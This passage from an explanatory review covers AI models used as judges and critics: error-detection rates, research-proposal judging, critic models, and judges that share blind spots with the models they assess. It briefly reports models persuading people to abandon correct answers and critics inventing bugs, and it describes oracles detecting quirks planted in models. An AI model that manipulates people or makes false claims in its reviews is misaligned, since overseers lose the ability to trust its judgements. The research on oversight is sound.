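Of the ten models in the main test, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best overall. It found 55% of the errors, and 46% of the passages it marked matched an error in the dataset. Claude Opus 4.7 found fewer of the errors (36%), but more of its marks matched (55%). Some of the unmatched marks may have been real errors, because the dataset leaves out anything the native speakers disagreed about.

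These figures may overstate the judges' ability, since earlier Gemini and GPT models helped build the dataset. No model caught more than 48% of the errors that people had found. The next table gives the range for the six best judges on the full dataset.

| Kind of error | Share the judges found |
|---|---|
| Plain language mistake | 36–72% |
| Wrong fact about a culture | 38–69% |
| Wrong connotation, such as the jasmine | 25–55% |
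| Cultural concept drawn too broadly or narrowly | 28–47% |
| Essential cultural context missing | 19–31% |

Missing context was the hardest for the judges, just as omissions are hard for human readers who don't know what an answer should contain.

With definitions and examples of each kind of error in its instructions, the open model Gemma 4 found 39% of the errors instead of 34%, but the share of its flags that were correct fell from 60% to 52%. Examples that covered only language mistakes and wrong facts made it worse at finding four of the five subtler kinds. A developer who leaves a kind of error out of a judge's examples because they don't know about it can therefore make the judge less likely to find it.

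### Judging research proposals

A research agent that can't recognise an unsound idea will spend money testing it. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn that without a reliable filter at the start, such agents could multiply flawed methods instead of advancing science.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers read each proposal and scored it alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

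Baig and colleagues recorded discussions between researchers to find out why they disagreed about which proposal was better. Before the discussions, two researchers agreed only 53% of the time. In 17% of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one did not know about relevant earlier work. Another 23% came from different expectations about the science, such as how well a technique would generalise.

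To get more reliable labels, the team kept only pairs in which a researcher felt highly confident after discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. They also limited how often any one proposal could appear. Other researchers agreed with the labels on the remaining 92 pairs an estimated 77% of the time. A more direct comparison, possible for only 50 of the pairs, put agreement at 83%.

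The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time. The others, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, did not clearly beat guessing, and the lowest score was about 41%. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so a score below 50% need not mean that a model judges worse than chance. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with human researchers.

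Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, which implies that it did much worse than chance on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Models tended to favour the proposal that answered the question more directly, although they and the researchers had been told not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, models scored 17 points higher on those 18 pairs. The models may have understood the proposals well enough but given too much weight to how directly they answered the question.

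Fable 5's score also depended on its reasoning setting, rising from 48% at the lowest to 60% at the highest. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* argued that neither the researchers nor the model had enough resources to form a considered opinion, since the researchers spent about ten minutes per proposal and the model could not search the web.

The labels also record what researchers prefer, not which proposals would succeed. In the study by Si and colleagues, experts rated AI-written ideas highly until other researchers tried them. *TasteVal* (2026) scores research judgement against the results of experiments, and the best model did better than the expert baseline. The two benchmarks use different tasks, so they don't contradict each other. But a model that disagrees with experts about a proposal may sometimes be right, and training it to agree with them would remove that advantage.

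### Critics and the people who use them

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (OpenAI, 2024), McAleese and colleagues trained a model based on GPT-4 to review code written by ChatGPT. They had contractors insert subtle bugs into some of the code, so they knew what a good review should find. The critic caught more of these bugs than people paid to review code did. Evaluators also preferred the critic's reviews to human ones in 63% of cases involving mistakes ChatGPT had made itself.

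The critic also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless, although most of those tasks did not involve code. This is direct evidence that a model can reveal failures that would otherwise have gone unrecorded.

The critic also invented bugs. People who worked with it wrote more thorough reviews than people working alone. Compared with the critic alone, these teams caught about as many bugs but reported fewer imaginary ones. So the people mainly helped by filtering the critic's claims, like the expert in the example at the start of this section. The reviewers could read code, so the experiment doesn't show that a critic would help someone who couldn't.

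*JuICE* provides newer evidence. Each native speaker marked an average of 2.26 errors per response, but the finished dataset has about 7.1 per response. Even if the two speakers assigned to a response never marked the same error, they would account for only 4.5 of these. So more than a third of the errors must have come from the models alone. Native speakers had overlooked these errors but accepted them when asked. Some may have accepted them too readily, like the translators who left false error marks in place, but at least two people had to agree.

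Both studies gave the critic's claims to people who could check them. To test whether a critic can raise non-experts to expert level, researchers would need to give the same wrong answers to three groups (experts, non-experts with a critic and non-experts without one) and compare how often each group approves them. They would also need to include right answers with false criticisms, because otherwise a non-expert who believes everything the critic writes would look like an expert.

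Other experiments suggest that non-experts would struggle with the false criticisms. Participants in Jones and colleagues' study often gave up correct answers when a persuasive model argued against them. Deciding how much a criticism matters may be even harder. The research agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study received many of the right objections but treated fatal and minor ones alike.

Non-experts can check a critic's claims more easily when the critic provides outside evidence and not just an explanation. They can run an input that makes a program crash, or look for a quotation on a cited page. To check a claim that a dose is too high for someone with kidney disease, they need a reliable reference to compare it with.

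### Shared blind spots

A judge is least useful when it has the same gaps in knowledge as the model it is judging. Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers, and 40 of them come from a misconception that the judge shares. The judge approves 95% of those and 15% of the rest, or 47 in all. If the developer adds another judge with the same misconception and requires both to approve, about 37 wrong answers still get through. If the second judge doesn't have the misconception and approves only 15% of all wrong answers, about 7 get through.

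These numbers are invented and assume that the judges' other mistakes are independent.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues had noticed that judges often overlooked fixes prompted by users, and tested whether a model judges poorly where it also answers poorly. They asked Gemini 3 Flash to correct answers containing planted errors, with and without a comment explaining the fix. It then judged pairs of answers from a smaller model, where only one answer in each pair had fixed the error. It chose the corrected answer 87.7% of the time for errors it could fix without the comment, and 72.2% for errors where it needed the comment.

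The difference fits a shared gap, but some errors may be harder for any model to notice. The 72.2% figure also shows that a model can often recognise a correction it could not produce, so a gap in its own answers doesn't make it useless as a judge.

An experiment by Fornasiere and colleagues, described in MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026), deals with the problem of difficulty more neatly. The researchers built "activation oracles", models trained to explain what is happening inside other models, from one model fixated on Italian food and another fixated on military submarines. Each oracle tended to miss its own fixation but caught the other one. Since the other oracle could detect the fixation each one missed, difficulty alone can't explain the result. The pattern also appeared in 20 models with secret words. But these oracles read internal activity, and the researchers had planted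 the quirks, so the size of the effect may differ when a judge reads ordinary answers.

Judges can also inherit blind spots from people. Szymanski and colleagues suspected that their judge disagreed with experts because its developer had trained it mostly on lay people's preferences, so they recruited lay users to test this. The judge's 80% agreement with lay users fits their explanation but doesn't establish it, since they did not vary the judge's training. Lay people and models might both prefer detailed answers for other reasons. A stronger test would be to train two copies of the same judge, one on experts' choices and one on non-experts', and compare how many wrong answers each approves.

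If the explanation is right, replacing non-expert raters with a judge would preserve the errors they share, though their random slips would mostly average out. The judge would label new preference data, and the next model would learn from those labels.

Using several judges helps if they fail in different ways. When Li and colleagues averaged the scores of GPT-4, Claude and a large Llama model, the panel did slightly better than its best member. GPT-4 was too harsh on short summaries and Llama on long ones, so their errors partly cancelled out. A panel of three weaker models did worse than its best member on three of the four qualities scored. The number of judges therefore mattered less than their quality and whether they made different mistakes.

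A developer can measure these differences with a set of wrong answers that experts have identified, sorted by kind of error. A judge that catches 90% of false statements and 20% of dangerous omissions could be a good replacement for crowd workers on false statements but a bad one on omissions, and its average score would not show this. The experts also need to find some of the errors without help from a model, since a set built only from errors that models had flagged would leave out any that all the models miss.

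Szymanski and colleagues suggest using model judges to eliminate the weakest systems and experts to compare the rest. This would save much expert time, but it depends on the judge correctly identifying the weakest systems. If one system makes obvious mistakes and another makes more serious ones that the judge doesn't detect, the judge will eliminate the wrong system before any expert has read its answers.
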